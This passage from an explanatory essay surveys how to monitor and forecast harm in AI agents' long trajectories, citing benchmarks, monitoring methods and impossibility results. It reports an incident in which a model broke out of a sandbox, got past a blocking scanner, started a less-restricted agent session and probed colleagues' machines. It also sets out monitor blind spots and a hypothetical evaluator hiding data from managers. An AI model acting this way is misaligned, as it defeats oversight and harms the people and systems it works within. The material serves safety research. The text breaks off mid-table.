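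Even an evaluator that correctly flags a trajectory may not be able to explain what went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on trajectories averaging 24 steps, in which the agent makes a dangerous mistake without being attacked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at separating risky trajectories from safe ones. When it also had to locate the risky steps to within three steps and name the exact type of failure, it scored 36. An administrator who learns only that something went wrong this month still has several thousand entries to search, and if the harm is cumulative, there may be no single bad step among them.

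*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reports that the best models distinguished malicious sequences from benign ones with up to 86 per cent accuracy. More capable models were not necessarily better, and neither simple changes to the instructions nor combining several models reliably helped.

Figures for agents' behaviour often come from a judge model, so evaluators' errors distort those figures too. Vijayvargiya and colleagues asked two experts to label a sample of GPT-4o's trajectories. The experts labelled 72 per cent unsafe, while the judge model, GPT-4.1, labelled only 36 per cent unsafe. The agents in that study may therefore have been more dangerous than the reported rates suggest.

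### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company came to monitor whole trajectories. Earlier that year, an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. During limited internal use, the model did things that tests before deployment had not revealed.

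One incident involved the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat program. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that was supposed to prevent outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

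In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted for the same problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then got past it in several steps. OpenAI presents this as an example of steps that can each look acceptable but together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

The model stated openly, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. An evaluator that reads the agent's explanations would have had clear evidence of this. As a precaution, Anthropic's classifier does not receive those explanations, so it would not have had that evidence.

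OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and gave users more ways to inspect long sessions. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models got worse at this during long runs. Finally, it built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

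To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. They caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It lists three examples:

- The model started a second session of a coding agent with fewer restrictions than the job required.
- When a machine it had been using disappeared, the model explored other machines without a good reason. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees.
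- The model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran.

OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and the test used only a small replayed set. OpenAI does not publish what share of misaligned actions the safeguards caught or how often they interrupted legitimate work. It says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. As OpenAI notes, a replayed session can take a different course from the original, so the safeguards may not be the reason an action did not happen again.

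The last example on the list also shows why a trajectory monitor should not replace per-action checks. The danger was in a single command, and an evaluator could have vetoed it after reading only that command.

### Adding up weak signals

Having a large model reread the full record after every command takes a lot of compute. It takes less compute to record each weak warning sign and raise an alarm when too many occur close together. The *cumulative-sum test*, from factory quality control, does this with a single running total.

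Suppose the company's evaluator marks every command that reaches outside the folders the agent was working in. One mark proves little, since about 10 per cent of ordinary commands get one. When the agent has strayed from its task, the share rises to 50 per cent. The test works as follows:

1. The total starts at 0.
2. After each command, the evaluator adds 3 if the command has a mark and subtracts 1 if it does not.
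3. If the total would fall below 0, the evaluator sets it to 0.
4. When the total reaches a chosen alarm level, the evaluator stops the agent and calls the administrator.

In symbols, with *w*ₜ equal to 3 or −1,

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ).

The weights reflect the strength of the evidence. A mark is five times as likely when the agent has strayed as when it hasn't, and a missing mark is 1.8 times as likely when the agent hasn't strayed as when it has. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.61 and 0.59, so a mark should count nearly three times as much as a missing one.

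With an alarm level of 9, twelve commands might go like this:

| Command | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The isolated mark on the second command has no lasting effect. The four marks among the last six commands trigger the alarm, although none of them would have justified a veto on its own.

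Setting negative totals to 0 prevents the agent from building up credit. During ordinary work, the weights average −0.6 per command, so without this step the total would be about −600 after 1,000 good commands. If the agent then strayed, the total would rise by an average of only 1 per command and take about 600 commands to return to 0. A harm budget has the opposite problem. Marks against it are never removed, so ordinary work would eventually use it up.

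The choice of alarm level is a compromise between false alarms and delay. If each command's mark is independent of the others, the average number of commands before an alarm is:

| Alarm level | Ordinary work (10% marked) | Agent has strayed (50% marked) | Milder problem (30% marked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92 | 5 | 12 |
| 9 | 515 | 9 | 22 |
| 12 | 2,505 | 12 | 34 |

Raising the level from 6 to 12 makes false alarms 27 times rarer but only about doubles the delay before an alarm when the agent has strayed, which is the test's main attraction. In practice, marks tend to cluster because a single legitimate job may need many files from another folder, so false alarms would be more frequent than in the table.

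The total tends to rise only if more than a quarter of the commands are marked. A problem that raises the share from 10 to 20 per cent could continue for a long time before the test detected it. The five transfers into the fund would not be marked, so they would add nothing to the total, and exposing the customer database took only two commands. The test suits steady drift, but detecting harmful combinations still requires an evaluator that understands what the earlier steps did.

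### False alarms

Snowflake, a data company, has published a review of its own trajectory monitor. The monitor had flagged 610 sessions of internal work with agents. Reviewers examined the original requests, the agents' actions, the authorisations and the results:

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Possible detection | 2 |
| Needs more information | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

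Only 3.4 per cent of the flagged sessions were confirmed detections. If every open case turned out to be real, the figure would be 8 per cent. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. Snowflake does not present the results as a measure of accuracy in normal use. The monitor also looks mainly for people who misuse agents for cyberattacks, although some of the confirmed cases involved agents that had gone beyond their instructions.

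Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as the security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks that a server agent does every day. Snowflake found that the technique an agent used and the monitor's confidence in its verdict were poor substitutes for knowing who had authorised the work. It now plans to prioritise ownership, authorisation, the scope of the request and the actual effect when deciding which cases to escalate.

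False alarms will outnumber real ones when harmful sessions are rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 does harm. An evaluator with GPT-5.4's error rates on ATBench would flag about 400 of the 1,000, and at most one alarm would be genuine. If the evaluator wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of safe sessions, it would still raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in most alarms may grow as careless as users who face a long run of permission prompts.

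### Records too long to read at once

Trajectories in *ATBench* average about 4,000 tokens (the words and parts of words a language model processes), and those in *HINTBench* average 24 steps. A month of server administration may produce several thousand entries, many with pages of output.

Models vary greatly in how well they handle long records. On the part of *ATBench* that combines long records with delayed dangers, GPT-5.4 judged 96 per cent of the trajectories correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78 per cent and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B 6 per cent. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reports that monitors became far less accurate when a sequence also contained unrelated harmless tasks, which make up most of a month of real work. OpenAI found that its agents forgot instructions during long runs, and a monitor built on a similar model could have the same weakness.

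Snowflake splits long sessions into overlapping pieces, has its monitor examine each piece, and combines the findings into one result for the session. The overlap keeps neighbouring events together but does not help with events that are far apart. If each piece of the server agent's record covers 100 commands, the command that copied the customer database on the 3rd of the month and the one that opened the test server on the 17th will never be in the same piece. The monitor would find nothing wrong with either command, so the combined result would show no problem.

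The evaluator could instead keep notes, such as "the test server now holds real customer data", and read them together with each new piece of the record. The notes would be much shorter than the full record, but the evaluator has to decide what to write down before it is clear which facts will matter. The copy made on the 3rd, for example, was a routine step in trying out an upgrade, so the evaluator might not have noted it. A safer approach is to record certain facts automatically, such as the location of every copy of customer data and the status of every safeguard. This works well for dangers the company already knows about, but the company again has to list them in advance.

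### Where one trajectory ends

An evaluator that reads a whole trajectory needs a definition of where the trajectory begins and ends. Using the session, the level at which Snowflake combines its findings, can separate steps that are harmful only together. If the company restarts its agent every morning, the month consists of about thirty sessions, and the two commands that exposed the database belong to different ones. A budget or running total that resets with each session also misses harm that accumulates across sessions.

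The company could group actions by the thing they affect. A record of everything that happened to the test server would include both commands, even if two different agents had run them. A record for each account would not be enough for the user with the house deposit, though, if the agent made its transfers from several accounts. That user needs one record for everything they own. An action can belong to several records, so the evaluator may have to check it against more than one.

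Longer records also reveal more about people. Snowflake removes sensitive details before its monitor reads a session and replaces identities with aliases that apply only within that session. This protects employees' privacy but makes it harder for the monitor to detect that two sessions involve the same person or machine.

When several agents work together, one may share information that is harmless until the recipient combines it with something else. If one agent sends a list of order numbers with addresses, and another sends the same order numbers with the items ordered, the agent that receives both can tell what each household bought. Liu and colleagues found that compliance with the rules on tools was 0.91 for single agents and 0.64 for teams, while compliance with the rules on files and other resources was 0.85 and 0.63. Team members followed the rules on whom they could communicate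 with (0.84) better than the rules on what they could share (0.58).

The difficulty grows with the number of agents. If a thousand agents exchanged messages and files during one job, an evaluator would have to merge their records chronologically to follow the exchange, and the merged record would be far longer than any in *ATBench* or *HINTBench*.

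## Forecasting where a sequence leads and when to stop it

An evaluator that merges the records of a thousand agents still sees only what has already happened. By the time the records look harmful, the damage may be done. Even if there is still time to prevent it, stopping an agent then can leave a job half finished, which is sometimes more dangerous than never starting it. To choose a good time to stop the agent, the evaluator has to forecast what will happen if the agent continues and if it stops.

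### Three moments in a failing task

Suppose the server agent has to move the shop's order database to a new server. A company rule says that the shop may only run on a complete copy. The agent proposes six actions:

1. Copy the database to the new server.
2. Count the orders in both versions. The count shows that the copy lacks 40,000 orders.
3. Write new settings that point the shop to the new server.
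4. Restart the shop with these settings.
5. Point the monitoring system to the new server.
6. Wipe the old server.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three moments in a record like this. The *signal*, here step 3, is the first step at which an evaluator could notice the risk. The *boundary*, step 4, is the step that breaks a rule. The *last preventable step*, step 6, is the latest one at which an intervention still prevents the harm. The evaluator reviews each action before it runs, so it can still save the missing orders by vetoing step 6.

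The researchers used these moments to train an evaluator, also called StepSafe, that can let an action run, pause to ask a question, or stop the agent. Its score for each decision depends on when it makes it:

| Step in the example | Let it run | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (before the signal) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 (signal) | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 4 (boundary) | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 (after the boundary) | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
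| 6 (last preventable step) | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The best response at step 3 is to ask the user, because the agent may have left out 40,000 test orders on purpose and the user can confirm this before anything breaks. At step 6, only a veto earns a positive score.

To measure timing, Gu and colleagues count back from the last preventable step. An intervention is timely if it comes at that step or the one before, early if it comes two or more steps before, and missed if it comes later or never. By this measure, vetoing step 4 is early, although step 4 breaks the company's rule and the training scores fully reward the veto. That veto would have left the shop running normally on the old server. A veto at step 6 counts as timely but leaves the shop worse off, because by then it has been running on the incomplete copy since the restart. The old server holds 40,000 orders that the new one lacks, and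 the new one holds every order placed since the restart, so neither can replace the other until somebody merges the orders.

GPT-5.6 Luna marked the three moments in existing trajectories. Other language-model agents wrote further cases, pairing each unsafe task with a harmless one that differs in a single detail, such as a permission or a recipient. Training compares each of StepSafe's answers only with other answers at the same point in the same record, so missing the danger at step 6 does not lower the score for correctly allowing step 1. StepSafe also learns from rules about when a risky-looking action is fine, which are drawn from its own false alarms.

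The researchers tested it on 4,033 trajectories from five benchmarks:

| Evaluator | Unsafe trajectories not stopped in time | Safe trajectories interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |

StepSafe performs fairly close to much larger general models. AgentDoG stops more harm, but it does so by intervening so often that it also interrupts most of the safe work. In a separate analysis of unsafe trajectories, the smaller version's first intervention was timely in 59.1 per cent, early in 19.5 per cent, and late or absent in 21.3 per cent.

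Marking a boundary works best when a single step breaks a rule. None of the forty server restarts breaks one by itself, so an annotator could mark a boundary only if the rules included the company's limit on the month's total.

### What the evaluator assumes will happen next

At step 3, an evaluator can foresee the loss of the missing orders only if it expects the agent to wipe the old server later. An evaluator's *assumed continuation* is what it assumes the agent will do after the action under review, and this assumption alone can determine the verdict.

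Suppose the shop keeps a standby database on a second server that takes over if the main one fails. The agent proposes to shut down the standby to save money (action A). It may later upgrade the main database (action B). An upgrade has a 20 per cent chance of ruining the main database, and for simplicity we assume nothing else threatens it. With the standby running, a failed upgrade does no harm. Without it, a failed upgrade does 1,000 units of harm, so B has an expected harm of 200 units after A. In past months, the agent upgraded the main database after half of its standby shutdowns.

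| Assumed continuation | Predicted harm of A |
|---|---|
| Nothing follows | 0 |
| The agent continues as it usually does | 0.5 × 200 = 100 |
| A later check will stop B | 0 |

The company's limit is 5 units per action, so the evaluator vetoes A only if it expects the agent to continue as usual.

Turner and colleagues assume that no further action follows when they project delayed effects, which makes the calculation easy. Their method detects harm that develops by itself, like the expired security certificates, but not harm that needs another action.

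Relying on a later check seems more realistic because the evaluator will review B, but the check may fail. GPT-5.4 caught 87 per cent of the unsafe trajectories in *ATBench*. If the later check missed 13 per cent of dangerous upgrades, A would have an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.13 × 200 = 13 units. The check would have to catch 95 per cent of dangerous upgrades to bring A's expected harm down to the limit.

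Even a perfect check might come too late. Suppose the agent dismantles the standby in three actions: it stops copying new orders there, wipes the disk, and returns the machine to the hosting company. None of these does any harm if nothing follows, and after each of them the evaluator could still veto an upgrade, so it approves all three. A week later, the supplier announces a serious flaw in the current version of the database. Leaving the flaw in place has an expected harm of 300 units. Upgrading would have had an expected harm of zero with the standby still running, but without it the expected harm is 200. The evaluator correctly recognises the danger of the upgrade but has no safe option left.

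To avoid this, the forecast has to include events that could force a later action. If a supplier announces such a flaw in one month out of ten, losing the standby leads to an expected loss of at least 0.1 × 200 = 20 units, even with a perfect check on every upgrade.

Expecting the agent to continue as usual is the best of the three assumptions here, and it also suits a harm budget. Action A raises the forecast from 0 to 100 units, which the evaluator deducts from the budget. If B follows, the forecast rises to 200, and the evaluator deducts the other 100 for B. If B never follows, the forecast falls back to 0, and the evaluator can restore the first 100. But it is difficult to know what is usual. If an agent's dangerous upgrades were all vetoed, its record contains no completed ones, and an evaluator that learned from that record could conclude that upgrades rarely follow.

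Agents may not adjust when a check is removed. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut 157 records of ordinary tool use at the point where a risk first arose and, in some cases, also just before the risky action. They then changed one feature of the situation at a time, which produced 1,249 test items, and asked 20 models for the next action. When they removed the opportunity to review an action before it took effect, 52.3 per cent of the cases that had been safe in the original situation became unsafe. This is partly because the same request counts as safer when it goes to a confirmation screen, but the models also often failed to compensate for the missing check.

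The models also acted unsafely much more often when no safe way to do the task remained. Frontier models (the most capable ones) did so in 5 to 7 per cent of items when a safe way existed and in 27 to 40 per cent when none did. For general open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the ranges were 12 to 22 per cent and 58 to 83 per cent. An evaluator that approves every step until no safe option remains is therefore relying on the agent when it is most likely to act unsafely.

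### Learning to forecast from finished tasks

A model can learn what usually follows an action by seeing many tasks together with their endings. *Janus* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method of this kind. In its example, an agent sets up software that calculates the lighting in a video game and depends on a particular graphics driver. Later, the agent is about to install a newer driver to train a model. The update is routine but would break the lighting software. A good evaluator would notice the conflict before the update runs.

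The training works as follows:

1. Language models invent a task and play out the agent's actions and the tools' replies, without running any real tools.
2. GPT-5.5 cuts each trajectory at important decisions. It labels the part before the cut as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and summarises what happened afterwards.
3. The model in training reads the part before the cut and writes several summaries of what might follow.
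4. The same model then judges the risk several times, using the record and one of its own summaries.

A verdict earns a reward mainly for matching the label. A summary earns

(1 − *λ*) × similarity + *λ* × usefulness,

where similarity measures how well it matches what really happened, and usefulness is the average reward of the verdicts based on it. With *λ* at 0.5, a summary that scores 0.4 for similarity and 0.9 for usefulness earns 0.65.

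Xiong and colleagues trained an evaluator model called VANGUARD on 75,180 examples. On four benchmarks covering both deliberate attacks and ordinary mistakes, the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes fell from 39.7 per cent without an evaluator to 7.1 per cent with VANGUARD. Six other defences averaged 23.0 per cent. The difference was largest on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans, where the rate was 7.5 per cent with VANGUARD and 32.3 per cent with the best alternative. On AgentDojo, the only benchmark that measured completion of harmless tasks, agents completed 68 per cent of them, the same as without an evaluator.

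The forecasts contributed to this result. When VANGUARD judged the record without writing a summary of what would happen next, unsafe outcomes on three of the benchmarks rose from 7.2 to 12.3 per cent, and it blocked more harmless work. Giving it a summary of what really happened next lowered the rate only from 7.2 to 5.2 per cent, so most of the remaining failures came from poor judgment rather than poor forecasts. Rewarding summaries only for their similarity to what really happened doubled the rate of unsafe outcomes; an accurate summary can still leave out the detail that matters for safety.

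VANGUARD also needed to read most of each trajectory. On the same three benchmarks, it let through 28.0 per cent of unsafe outcomes when given only the first quarter of each trajectory, 17.5 per cent when given half, and 12.1 per cent when given three quarters. Early in a task, the trajectory may not yet contain anything that predicts the harm.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the actions of agents that operate a computer through its screen. It prompts a language model to describe how an action would immediately change the screen and whether it would move the task forward, create an obstacle that cannot be undone, or lead away from the goal. It avoids predicting the future step by step because each predicted step can add an error and something unexpected may happen at any point. The model then lists the safety rules that the described effects would break. If the resulting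 risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise both the action and its plan.

For example, an agent that needs a newer version of Python for a project might upgrade the operating system's own copy. The project then runs, but system programs stop working. An evaluator that considers only the next screen would probably approve the upgrade.

An agent based on GPT-4o followed the safety rules in 99 per cent of OS-Harm tasks with Qwen3-Max as the predictor, up from 87 per cent without an evaluator. The share of tasks it completed also rose, from 22 to 35 per cent. On WASP, which tests whether hostile text on web pages can divert an agent, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent.

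These results are weaker evidence about delayed harm than they seem. The reported percentages correspond to 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password as readable text. Without an evaluator, the agent followed the rules in 41 of them. With SafePred it followed them in all 44, but only in 41 when the long-range forecast was removed, so the evidence for the forecast rests on three tasks. Chen and colleagues give a completion rate of 35 per cent for these tasks, but that is also their figure for the whole benchmark. Their separate results for short-term risks imply that the correct figure is 25 per cent, which is one more completed task than without an evaluator.

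They also trained a small predictor, SafePred-8B, using 1,575 examples that larger models had produced on OS-Harm. On OS-Harm, it was about as safe as a much larger model. It did less well when Gu and colleagues tested it on their five benchmarks, failing to stop 36.1 per cent of unsafe trajectories in time and interrupting 34.8 per cent of safe ones.

### Searching for unlikely endings

VANGUARD and SafePred each base their verdict on a single forecast, but an agent can continue in many ways. A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent may do the same task safely in one run and dangerously in the next. If 1 per cent of runs end badly, ten test runs will all end safely about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and 100 test runs will all end safely more than a third of the time.

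In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) propose searching for bad outcomes rather than waiting for them to occur. Their program, BOA, measures an agent's safety before deployment and doesn't check its actions during real work.

BOA searches a tree of the agent's possible runs, extending each branch a few words at a time. When a branch ends in a valid tool call, BOA runs the call in a test environment and continues from the result. It first explores many different beginnings, then concentrates on the branches that a judge model rates most likely to become unsafe. To keep the search manageable, it drops any branch that is much less likely than a typical run of the same length. The user sets the cutoff.

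The result is a *safety score*, defined as

total probability of the safe trajectories ÷ total probability of all trajectories that are likely enough to count.

Suppose three trajectories are likely enough to count. Two are safe, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, and one is unsafe, with a probability of 0.05. The safety score is the probability of the two safe trajectories divided by the combined probability of all three, 0.85 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.94. A single test run would probably have followed a safe trajectory and shown no problem.

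Lin and colleagues tested four models on 72 tasks. Some were tasks on which every model had behaved safely in an ordinary test, where the model always picks its most likely next word. On these tasks, even the best model, Llama-3.1 70B, had an average safety score of 0.88. Over all the tasks, the two safest models scored 0.53 and 0.52, though the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. The search took two to six minutes per task on average.

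All four models are old, and the scores may exaggerate the danger. In the experiments, the score is the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge model classified as safe, and the search focuses on branches that look unsafe. A score of 0.53 therefore doesn't mean that the agent would misbehave in 47 per cent of real runs. BOA is more reliable for finding dangerous trajectories that ordinary tests miss and for comparing agents under the same conditions.

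A search like this could show the company with the web shop how often the agent upgrades the database after shutting down the standby, including variants that have not yet occurred. But the search would have to follow the agent through weeks of simulated work, and the number of branches grows with every action.

### Do forecasts make agents safer?

A correct forecast prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined the whole path from forecast to action. They compared three settings:

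- With **no forecasts**, the agent acts on its own judgment, within the ordinary permissions of its environment.
- With **optional forecasts**, it can ask a predictor about an action and then do as it likes.
- With **enforced forecasts**, the predictor checks each eligible action, and the agent has to revise any action that the check blocks.

They used digital tasks from Liu and colleagues' study of innocent requests, and household tasks in a simulated home. In the main comparison, the same model was both agent and predictor. Each cell below lists the scores without forecasts, with optional forecasts and with enforced forecasts, in that order. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

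| Model | Following safety rules, digital tasks | Completing digital tasks | Completing household tasks safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

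Enforced forecasts, which can block an action, made all four models safer in the digital tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, although GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less work. In the household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash improved. The study's results favour enforced forecasts for office-like work.

Optional forecasts did little good. In the digital tasks, agents consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 per cent of trajectories and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was at most 20 per cent. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to skip further checks and go ahead with what they had already prepared. Reassurance from a predictor may lead an otherwise careful agent to take more risks.

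The checks also greatly increased token use. On the digital tasks, an agent used about 135,000 tokens per task without forecasts, 288,000 with optional forecasts and 850,000 with enforced ones, 6.3 times as many as without forecasts. On the household tasks, enforced forecasts increased token use to 3.2 times the level without forecasts. Much of the increase comes from resending the record and the rules to the predictor for every check, and from the agent's revisions.

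Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts separately from the agents. They gave seven models the beginning of a recorded trajectory and asked whether a particular action, up to six steps ahead, would be risky. Several models found a much smaller share of the risky actions when they had to predict beyond the current action. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are safe. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that always answers "safe" is 90 per cent accurate but finds none of the risky ones. For some models the decline was not steady, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, declined comparatively little.

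Each of these forecasts, however, concerns one later action, so it does not measure the cumulative risk by that point. If each of six actions has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing an outage, a perfect predictor of single actions would give 5 per cent each time, while the chance of at least one outage is about 26 per cent. For the forty restarts, the correct label for every action would be "safe". The company would need a predictor that estimates how much harm the whole sequence will have done by the end of the month.

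The most surprising result came from damaging the forecasts on purpose. The researchers did this with Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks:

| What the agent received | Following safety rules | Completing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal enforced forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecast reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

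Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety can improve even when an agent does not properly use a forecast's content. That is true, but the irrelevant text replaced only the predictor's explanation, and its original verdict could still block dangerous actions. The comparison suggests that these vetoes provided most of the safety, while good explanations helped the agent find another way to finish the job.

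Reversing the forecast changed the verdict too, so the system tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. The agent then completed almost nothing, and an agent that does little has few chances to break rules. This is a good reason never to judge an evaluator by its safety score alone.

Trying the action in a copy of the environment gave the predictor real evidence instead of a guess, but it made the agent no safer than ordinary forecasts did. The trial showed only the action's immediate effects, and violations still occurred later in the trajectory. A trial of shutting down the standby database, for example, would show no immediate problem.

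### Harm that a filter cannot compute in time

Better training and more computing power may improve these forecasts, but any outside check has limits. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that filters, programs that read a model's inputs or outputs without access to its internal workings, cannot reliably separate harmful from harmless text for every possible model.

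The main proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which a person can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. In the best-known kind, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, and adding computers doesn't help because each squaring needs the previous result. If such puzzles exist, then for some models and harmful requests, no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from innocent ones, because only the model has enough time to uncover the harmful content.

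A second result, about outputs, is closer to the problem of forecasting an action's effects. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another that takes about as long to run, and a measure of harm. The new model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The measure represents what happens in the world after the output. A consequence can therefore be certain to follow from an action and still take too long for anyone to work out in advance.

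The proofs depend on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and on models and a measure of harm that the researchers designed for them. They don't show that ordinary models behave like this, or that filters fail on most harmful requests. They also don't directly apply to a server agent that deletes backups to save space, because it isn't hiding anything in a puzzle. Ball and colleagues reply that flaws that look artificial in theory can become real problems. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, in which thieves used such a flaw to take more than $60 million.

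Ball and colleagues also apply their results to Scientist AI. A predictor weaker than the agent can't block every harmful request, and if the predictor is equally capable, they ask why anyone would still use the untrusted agent. One answer is that Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals and so could not do the agent's job. They also argue that judging harm sometimes requires agency, because the only way to learn what an action does may be to carry it out. Whether a good forecaster must acquire goals is a separate question.

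The theorems leave several kinds of protection possible. They concern filters that see a model only from the outside, so a developer who can examine its internal workings may detect things that a filter can't. They also assume that the filter must let innocent requests through. An evaluator could instead refuse any action whose effects it can't work out, though it would then refuse some harmless ones. And the shop can follow a rule to always keep a tested standby without forecasting whether an upgrade will fail.

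## Whether long-range prediction requires long-range goals

An evaluator that forecasts the state of the shop months ahead needs much the same foresight as an agent that plans months ahead. If the evaluator also developed preferences about the distant future, it could gain from acquiring power, as such an agent could. The company would then have to worry about a second system, which could block anything the agent does.

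A *long-horizon goal* is a preference about distant outcomes that influences which outputs a system selects. The argument that an evaluator can do without one runs as follows:

1. To catch cumulative harm, an evaluator needs predictions that reach as far ahead as the harm does.
2. Predicting an outcome is different from preferring it.
3. A model trained only for accuracy gets no reward for steering outcomes.
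4. A fixed rule outside the model can turn its predictions into vetoes.
5. So an evaluator can have long-range foresight without long-horizon goals.

Long-range prediction is needed less often than the argument implies. A fixed baseline protected the shop's disk reserve without any forecast, and a budget for restarts needs only an estimate for each restart. Assessing the dismantling of the standby database did require a forecast, because it had to account for a flaw that the supplier might announce only later. A company that uses simple rules wherever they work depends on its forecaster for fewer decisions.

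### Three evaluators with one forecast

Suppose three evaluators use the same predictor, which estimates how much each command will add to the shop's total harm over the next year. The *reporter* passes the estimate to the administrator. The *gatekeeper* vetoes the command if the estimate exceeds 5 units. The *minimiser* picks whichever verdict leads to the least harm over the year.

The agent proposes to e-mail the managers a list of last month's vetoes. The e-mail itself harms nobody, but the predictor estimates a 10 per cent chance that the managers will find the evaluator too strict and relax its limit, which would lead to 20 units of extra harm. The expected harm is therefore 0.1 × 20 = 2 units. The reporter states this figure and the gatekeeper allows the e-mail. The minimiser blocks it, because the year's expected harm is 2 units lower if the managers never receive the list. Withholding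 information from the managers thus serves the minimiser's goal of reducing harm, even though nobody gave it the goal of protecting its own authority.

The gatekeeper can also have this problem. If the chance of a relaxed limit were 40 per cent, the estimate would be 8 units and the gatekeeper would block the e-mail too. With a limit of zero, it would make the same choice as the minimiser in the original case. To avoid this, the company would have to exclude some consequences from the estimate, such as harm that follows only because properly informed managers change the rules.

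LawZero's broad definition of caring also covers the gatekeeper as a whole, since predicted consequences influence its verdicts. Bengio and colleagues accept that the gatekeeper is deliberately sensitive to consequences, but they claim that the predictor inside it has no preference about them. The preference is in a rule that people wrote and can inspect, and that can only block actions. The argument's conclusion is therefore true of the predictor but only partly true of the whole gatekeeper.

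Even a predictor may acquire preferences, because a model that learns to continue human text learns to write as people with goals would write. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by labelling the training data. For example, a supplier's assurance that an update is safe becomes the record "the supplier wrote that the update is safe", and the predictor has to assign a separate probability to the update being safe. The paper sets requirements for this labelling but does not provide a finished method.

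Ball and colleagues object that sometimes the only way to learn what an action does is to carry it out, and this objection also applies here. Bengio and colleagues would let the program around the predictor run searches and simulations, but only to answer the current question more accurately. That helps with effects that a simulation can reproduce. Other effects would remain uncertain, so the evaluator would have to be more cautious about them.

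### When accuracy rewards steering

A reward for accuracy can become a reward for steering if predictions affect what they predict. Suppose the shop shows its customers a forecast of the chance that a popular lamp will sell out this week. The higher the forecast, the more customers hurry to buy one. If *p* is the forecast, the real chance is

0.1 + 0.8*p*.

Only a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. But suppose the shop scores the forecasts by their squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the lamp sells out and 0 if it doesn't:

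| Forecast | Real chance of selling out | Expected squared error |
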